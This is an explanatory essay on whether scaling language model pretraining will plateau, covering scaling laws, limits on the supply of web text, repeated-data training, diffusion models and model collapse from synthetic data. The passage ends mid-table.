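# Whether scaling language pretraining will plateau, and which abilities stay hard

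## What is pretraining, and what would count as a plateau?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one in stages, and pretraining is the first and most general. The network works through an enormous corpus of web pages, books and code, predicting at each point what comes next. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the text that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. Nobody labels the text or explains grammar, French geography or Python. The network learns what it does about these subjects because it helps with the prediction.

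For several years, the dependable way to make a more capable model was to scale up pretraining, using a larger network, more text and more computer time. Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers had looked to new network designs for progress. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead their own AI companies, have both said that the discovery of regular "scaling laws" led them to bet on size. Since 2024, people have argued about whether scaling is still worthwhile. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "plateau" to mean several different things.

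### Tokens, loss and compute

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is often a common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web corpus of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven words for every ten tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty over text the model has not seen. For example, if the next token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of one half has a penalty of 0.69, while a model that gave it one in a hundred has a penalty of 4.6. A loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely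 tokens. Loss cannot reach zero because some tokens can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a novelist is about to give a new character. Loss also depends on how the text is cut into tokens and which text is used for the test, so two laboratories' losses are comparable only if both match.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. All later training is called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score for the result. The chatbots and agents that people use have been through both stages. This makes it harder to tell from outside whether pretraining has plateaued, because a product can improve while its base model does not.

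The last quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. Let N be the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D the number of tokens in training. Running the network forwards on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice that. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and a whole training run costs

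C ≈ 6ND.

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of the model means halving the text it trains on. Much of the early work on scaling was about how to balance the two.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, calls such laws among the most critical empirical findings in the field, and describes them as being at bottom about how to divide scarce compute between N and D. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

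L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size. A sets how large this loss is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. B and β do the same for the extra loss from limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

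With those exponents, each doubling of the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and each doubling of the text removes about 18% of the data term, while E does not change. One intuition for this shape is that the most common patterns in language appear constantly, so even a small model learns them early, while each further pattern is rarer and helps with fewer predictions. This is only an intuition, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, says the field often understands such matters from experience and "not super well theoretically".

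### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a correction

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers (the design used in nearly all language models) of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not bottlenecks. Ten times the compute, allocated efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. Their simple power laws predicted that loss would keep falling towards zero, though they noted that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". They advised spending most additional compute on larger models. As Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text.

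Developers largely followed this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size that gave the lowest loss within each. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses. In all three estimates, the best model size and the best amount of text grew in roughly equal proportion as compute increased.

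They traced the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to two causes. The first is the learning rate, the size of the adjustment after each batch, which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a long run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. The second is that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly as models grow.

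The test was Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as much training text (1.4 trillion tokens), trained with about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may train a smaller one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

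Chinchilla's advice held up better than the constants in its formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded its constants; rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A more serious fault was that the fitting program averaged errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. The refit gives about 20, and raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

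### What the formula gives for a larger Chinchilla

Most people still quote the original rounded constants, which are good enough to show how the law behaves. For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. The table shows the effect of scaling that model up in two ways.

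| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times, both scaled | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times, both scaled | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times, both scaled | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |
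| 10 times, text held | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 100 times, text held | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.87 |
| No limit, text held | unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

When model and text grow together, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, the next by 0.05 and the third by 0.04. A hundredfold increase halves the gap between the loss and its floor. If the text stays fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss can't fall below 1.85, however large the model.

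These small differences in loss matter. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so a gap of about 0.06 in predicted loss went with a gap of nearly eight percentage points on MMLU. Limited text accounts for 0.25 of Gopher's predicted loss, and limited size for only 0.05.

The refitted constants predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a larger model trained with a hundred times the compute. The original constants predict 1.81 for that larger model, which is below the refit's floor. The refit also cuts the data term for 1.4 trillion tokens by more than half, from 0.163 to 0.075, so a shortage of text would raise the loss correspondingly less. Two fits to much the same experiments can thus disagree on both how to allocate compute and how much further the loss can fall.

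The form of the equation is also open to dispute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling papers, found that 45 fitted a power law and that most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Those details can change the conclusion. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that links model size and data differently. The two predicted the most distant training runs about equally well when fitted to a full grid of runs, but when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the alternative's. Extrapolating to models a thousand times larger means using the formula where there is the least evidence for it.

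### Slower gains are what the law predicts

In November 2024, amid press reports that new models had disappointed their makers, the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that adding more data must bring smaller and smaller gains. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not know ten times as much after reading a hundred more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was true and that everyone in the field already knew it in detail, writing, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had been using the curves that describe these diminishing returns to plan their models.

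Gwern's reply seems right, and the table supports it. Each row improves less than the one before, but every row lies exactly on the law. A slowdown is surprising only when a model does worse than the law predicts for its size and data, and showing that requires the laboratory's own loss measurements. Impressions of a new product are not enough, partly because the compute used to train it is often unknown. Gwern estimated that compute grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If a successor had only ten times the compute, we should expect a subtle improvement, and it would not imply a plateau of any kind.

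### Four kinds of plateau

A loss plateau would mean that models are nearing the irreducible floor, where further scaling can barely reduce loss. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor using the original constants and 0.16 using the refitted ones. Nobody has observed the floor. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite data, and each estimate applies only to one kind of text tokenized in one way. Reaching the floor might not end progress. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites experiments on other kinds of generative model in which performance on a further task, such as classification after fine-tuning, kept improving as loss approached its floor. The last few hundredths of loss may contain much of what is difficult and useful in a text.

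A data plateau would come from running out of usable text. Even if the law held perfectly, progress would slow because D would stop growing and the data term would stop shrinking, as in the lower rows of the table. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model of one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one of ten trillion parameters 216 trillion. Their experiments used each token less than once on average, so their formula doesn't show how well repeated text can replace fresh text.

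Scaling would reach a cost plateau when further improvement was possible but not worth the price. With the original constants, the first 0.07 reduction in loss beyond Chinchilla takes 10 times the compute. A second equal reduction multiplies compute by about another 35, and a third by more than another 3,000. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the C in these laws is best understood as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that omits most details of how a system carries it out. Better chips and software can make that work cheaper without changing the curve. When scaling reaches a cost plateau therefore depends as much on engineering and what buyers will pay for a slightly better model as on the exponents.

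An ability plateau would mean that loss keeps falling while the things people want from a model stop improving. The scaling law cannot rule this out, because it contains no term for arithmetic, honesty or planning. Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven across the 57 MMLU subjects, with better scores in 51 but worse scores in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a meta-analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho, found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. This suggests that abilities are hard to forecast, not that they will plateau, since an ability that does not follow a smooth curve may jump as well as stall. Falling loss is therefore weak evidence about any one skill, and checking for an ability plateau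 requires testing the ability itself.

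## How much human text is left, and how far does reusing it help?

Demand for training text is growing much faster than supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year. When a shortage of text would cause a plateau depends on how much text exists now and how much developers gain by training on it more than once.

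### Counting the web

Most later work relies on an estimate of the text on the indexed web by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Using Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, they calculated that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, these middle values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulations, which carried the uncertainty in each number through to the result, gave a median of 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

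They also estimated the total from how much people write online. Internet users posted between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion. That total includes pages and posts that search engines can't reach, so they treated it as an upper bound.

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues cite one experiment in which about a tenth of the original Common Crawl text gave the best results, and adding the rest was no better than repeating the best part. They concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable once duplicates are removed, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the median stock. They then multiplied this by three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times, and arrived at an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens.

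To estimate demand, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. (Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion.) At that rate, a 40-fold increase to 400 trillion takes a little over four years. They combined this trend with a projection of available compute and estimated that the stock would be used up between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A compute-optimal run on that much text would need about 5×10^28 FLOP, a thousand times their figure for GPT-4. If developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, the stock would run out about a year earlier.

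On the same trend, the largest training sets of 2026 would hold about 58 trillion tokens, more than the low estimate of the filtered stock.

The 2022 version of the forecast was more pessimistic. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revision draws on two findings from 2023, that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than curated collections and that repeating text works fairly well. The first forecast seems to have defined "high-quality text" too narrowly.

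How strictly to filter web text depends on the length of the training run. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, sorted web documents with a quality classifier and mixed the better ones with unfiltered text. In short runs, roughly the top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion training tokens, a broader set, roughly the top 10%, gave a lower loss because the smaller set had been repeated too many times. By 30 billion tokens, the broader set had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1% alone. A developer with more compute therefore has reason to loosen the filter, which a single figure for the stock of "good" text doesn't reflect.

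### Text that crawlers cannot reach

The estimate of 510 trillion tokens does not account for whether developers have permission to use the text. They can lose access when a website blocks crawlers or a publisher licenses its archive exclusively to another developer. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, losing half the indexed web brings the shortage forward by less than ten months. Losing the best half would do more harm, since a newspaper archive is more useful to a developer than the same number of tokens from comment threads.

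Private text would help only briefly, for the same reason. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone will, because training on private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also probably of lower quality than web pages, and rival companies hold separate parts of it.

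Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues judged too little to prevent a shortage. They still expected developers to find a way around it, chiefly through model-written text and training on other kinds of data. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

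### What a second pass is worth

Until about 2023, most developers trained large models on each piece of text once. To test how much repeating text hurts a model, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on portions of a web corpus, some for as many as 1,500 passes. The largest model's final loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

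To turn this into a law, they replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

effective data = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, so R = 3 after four passes. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues found it to be about 15 (lecture slides by Lyu (2026) give 15.39), so each further repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

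| Passes | Worth in fresh passes | Average worth of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

So four passes are nearly as good as four times the text, and endless repetition helps no more than having 16.4 times the text. As a rough guide, with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, four passes would cut the data term of the loss from 0.163 to about 0.113, and endless passes would cut it to 0.075. Unlimited fresh text would cut it to zero.

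The law similarly discounts parameters beyond the best number for the unique text. Those extra parameters lost value faster than repeated text did, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers short of text to put slightly more of any additional compute into further passes than into a larger model. In their test on 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla rule. They also found that adding Python code to a scarce supply of ordinary language could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

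### When repetition does harm

Under this law, another pass over the same data never does harm, even when it doesn't help. But real models overfit as they start to memorise quirks of the training documents, so loss on the training text keeps falling while loss on unseen text starts to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this and said their formula leaves it out. Kim and colleagues point out that the fit also excluded most of the runs that overfitted. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise in loss on unseen text, both in fine-tuning and with general pretraining text.

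Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute were unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the usual recipe of more passes and more parameters. Both eventually made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and their best loss was 3.75.

They then turned up the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a network's parameters slightly at every step, so that a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up. This makes it harder for the network to store one-off details. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For the larger models here, the best value was more than 30 times that. With this change, and with the number of passes tuned to between 8 and 16, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed a simple curve:

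L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so making one model larger soon stops helping.

Kim and colleagues got a better result with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and text order, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation they cite is that a single network tends to learn to use one of several useful clues in the text, while independently trained networks learn to use different ones. They extrapolated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique text to match that loss, compared with 2.29 times as much to match weight decay alone.

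Those two figures are estimates of unreachable limits, and the 3.17 comes from fitting a curve to the end points of other fitted curves. The models that Kim and colleagues actually trained showed smaller but still large gains of 2.09 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. To avoid this, the researchers used distillation: they had the ensemble write new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one fresh 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The gains carried over to simple science and common-sense questions, where the best ensemble beat the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by 9% on average.

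In a more practical test, the researchers continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. But the single model used its original authors' settings, and part of the ensemble's gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, so better tuning explains some of the difference.

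### The 2026 laws

Several groups have since tried to write a law that includes the harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is

P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. A large model has more room to memorise, and a small text gives it less to memorise, so both make repetition more costly. In their fuller version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

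This changes the recommended model size and number of passes over the data. With 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, the Muennighoff law recommends 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new law recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower, and so better, perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 17.7 against 19.3. They trace the conflict between the laws to a choice of method in the earlier analysis. Strong weight decay cut their penalty by about 70%, which helps to explain Kim and colleagues' results.

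*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gets the same U-shaped curve from two power laws that move in opposite directions, one fitted to the training loss and the other to the gap between training and test loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, object to the Chinchilla formula. Because it adds a size term to a separate data term, it predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount for every model. In their runs the increase was greater for larger models, and a formula that couples the two terms fitted better.

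Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the idea of effective data but let R* vary. They found that repeats are worth less in larger models and when there is more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same constants give about 0.6, so endless repetition would help less than doubling the amount of unique text. The 0.6 figure extrapolates to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, using constants with wide error bars, but it is far below 15.

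Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the opposite effect of text per parameter. They measured the value of a repeat directly, by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. On average, repeats fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. They argue that working backwards from a fitted law, as Qin and colleagues did, turns tiny errors in the loss into large errors in the value of a repeat. When they applied that method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. Chai and Xiong's method looks more direct, but they trained without weight decay, which Qin and colleagues had tuned, so the two sets of runs are not directly comparable.

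Chai and Xiong's results also explain much of the disagreement about model size. The harm they measured from repetition depends on almost the same quantity as Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, repeats times parameters divided by unique tokens. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes falls from about 15 at 127 million parameters to fewer than four at 2 billion, but for ordinary web text it stays near four if the amount of text grows along with the model. Studies that seemed to contradict each other had often held different things fixed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves a related result for linear regression, a much simpler problem, where a larger dataset can be repeated more times before the benefit fades.

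How well repetition works also depends on the type of text and the order of training. Code tolerates less repetition than prose. Training on one chunk of text many times in a row is far worse than returning to it once per pass through the data.

Scarce text can also be reused more times when it is mixed with plentiful text. Sedova and colleagues mixed limited German text with plentiful English and found that they could use the German 15 to 20 times before loss on German began to rise. This helps with small languages and specialised fields. Still, Chai and Xiong found that every partly repeated mixture they tried did worse than an all-fresh one. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeating a moderately sized subset many times does the most damage.

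Min (2026) reports the most optimistic results in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. She changed the training recipe instead of the law. She used smaller batches, so the network processes less text between adjustments. This makes the adjustments noisier, which seems to discourage memorising. She also cut and joined the documents differently on each pass, and tuned how the network stores its vocabulary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 passes, and one with 153 million kept improving for 240.

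Training with small batches takes longer because it requires many more steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one. Min extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion unique tokens this way would take more than 20 years.

| Work | Parameters | Unique tokens | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 8 to 16, at 200 million tokens |
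| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | 3 to 5 in the runs they recommended |
| Sedova and colleagues | 101 million to 805 million | 10 million to 2.5 billion of scarce text | up to 15 to 20, mixed with fresh text |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | tuned for each model |
| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion | about 4 at 3 billion parameters (extrapolated) |
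| Chai and Xiong | 14 million to 2 billion | 1 billion, or in proportion to the model | 15 falling to 4 as models grow on fixed text |
| Min | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 333 million to 3 billion | 32 to 240, at 1 billion tokens |

All of these runs are tiny. Kim and colleagues' main corpus was one 75,000th the size of Llama 3's. Training their 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, nearly four million times less than the estimate for GPT-4. Small corpora suit this work because they let a university simulate a future with plentiful compute and scarce text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark that fixes the text at 100 million tokens and leaves compute almost unlimited. But if the value of repeating text changes with model size, as several of these papers find, results from small models may not apply to large ones.

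### Do diffusion models get more from the same text?

Some researchers think the better answer is a different kind of model. A diffusion language model learns by filling in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary (or autoregressive) model learns by predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same document gives the diffusion model a new prediction task every time.

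*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (July 2025) argued that diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones when training data is limited. Ni, Liu and colleagues extended this work in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model for about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of Python, and it overtook an autoregressive model trained under matched conditions. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters and only 1 billion unique tokens of training data, scored above 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

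The rebuttal is that the ordinary models in these comparisons had too little protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly masking tokens, and reports that ordinary models catch up when they get similar noise and weight decay. Xu and colleagues tested this at 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The second result is close to a tie, because a diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its true loss. When they added random masking to a well-tuned ordinary model, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

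Ni and colleagues had already said that adding noise helps ordinary models but does not close the gap. Xu and colleagues' comparison used 100 million tokens, a hundredth of the size of the Python corpus, so it doesn't show what happens at that larger size. On present evidence, most of the advantage seems to come from the masking, which developers can use without changing the type of model.

### When does text become the binding limit?

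The 2028 forecast already includes reuse, because Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the filtered stock by three to five before comparing it with demand. Adding Muennighoff and colleagues' gains to that date would count reuse twice. Without reuse, the same trend would use up the filtered stock between about 2026 and 2027.

Newer results move the projected date of the text shortage in both directions, but not very far. Chai and Xiong found that, at about 20 tokens per parameter, five passes over the same text are worth roughly as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text. This is the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, and it brings the projected 2028 shortage forward by a few months. If Qin and colleagues' law holds for very large models, the shortage comes about a year earlier. If Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain survives at full scale, it comes nearly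 two years later, around 2030. Achieving that gain would take a lot of compute, since it means training many models on the same text, but developers will have compute to spare if text is what they lack.

I would therefore expect text to become the main constraint somewhere between 2027 and 2030 if training sets keep growing at the old rate.

 

The limit would take effect gradually. Each extra pass over the same text would improve models a little less, and developers would have to get more of their improvement from larger models, better recipes and other sources of training data. The estimate of how much text exists also adds more uncertainty than any of the repetition laws. Villalobos and colleagues give an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens for the indexed web. The upper end is about 16 times the lower, a difference equal to about three years of growth in demand.

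## Can text written by models replace human text?

Developers can also stretch a limited supply of human text by having a language model write more. Researchers call this text synthetic data, and developers already use trillions of tokens of it. How far it can replace human text depends on how the model produces it and where the information in it comes from.

### Four kinds of synthetic text

In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a human-written document, such as a web page, and asks for the same content as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a worked problem. Most of the facts come from the page, though the model can add material from its training and leave some of the original out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), originals averaged 1,243 tokens and rephrased versions 708, so rephrasing probably loses some detail.

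A model can write textbooks and exercises from little more than a topic, filling in the rest from what it has already learned. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Phi's developers said such text improved reasoning, but acknowledged that it was weakly grounded in fact and could make a model trained on it more likely to invent things.

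Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes while working toward an answer. They add computation, since each step may state something that followed from the question but that nobody had written down. Meta has used synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining and post-training.

Checking a model's solutions with a separate program adds outside information about which ones are correct. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the program runs the code against tests or verifies the proof, then discards the failures. This works only where a reliable checker exists, mostly in mathematics and programming.

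### How model collapse happens

The best-known warning about synthetic data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). The researchers asked what would happen once earlier models had written much of the text on the web. In their basic set-up, one model learns from real data and generates a new dataset, a second model learns only from that dataset and generates another, and so on. They called the resulting decline model collapse. Models first lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to it and usually has much less variety.

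The simplest case is a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw n values from it, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and use those two numbers to define the next curve. Then draw n values from the new curve and repeat. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance is too small by a fraction 1/n on average. After t generations, the average variance is

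σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, each generation loses 1%, so about 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. With n = 10,000, 99% is still left after 100 generations.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses this correction. It keeps the average variance across many chains of models constant, but the variance in any single chain still shrinks towards zero because the errors multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance. With n = 100, a typical chain again has a little over a third of its variance left after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates it from the previous generation's samples and nothing pulls it back towards the original.

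Rare items disappear for a related reason. A phrase that appears on average once in a thousand draws is missing from more than a third of samples of a thousand. If the next model learns only what is in its sample, the phrase is lost permanently. Shumailov and colleagues call this sampling error the primary cause of collapse. Real networks add further error because they can't represent every distribution exactly and because training doesn't find the best fit.

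Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then gave it each 64-token block of the training set and had it generate the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset of the same size to train the next generation. Over nine generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, and also more strange sequences that it would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

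This experiment fine-tuned an existing model instead of pretraining a new one each time, which would have taken far more compute. It also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards some variety by itself.

### What changes when the human text stays

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all the old data in every generation is unrealistic. They pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each generation, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original set contained, and the researchers either replaced the previous training set with these stories or added them to it. Loss on unseen stories rose steadily when they replaced the data, but when they added to it, loss stayed level or fell for every model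 they tried. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic too.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which allows an exact calculation. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the new data in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. In a third case, each generation discards the old data but writes a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The contributions then shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly.

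| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
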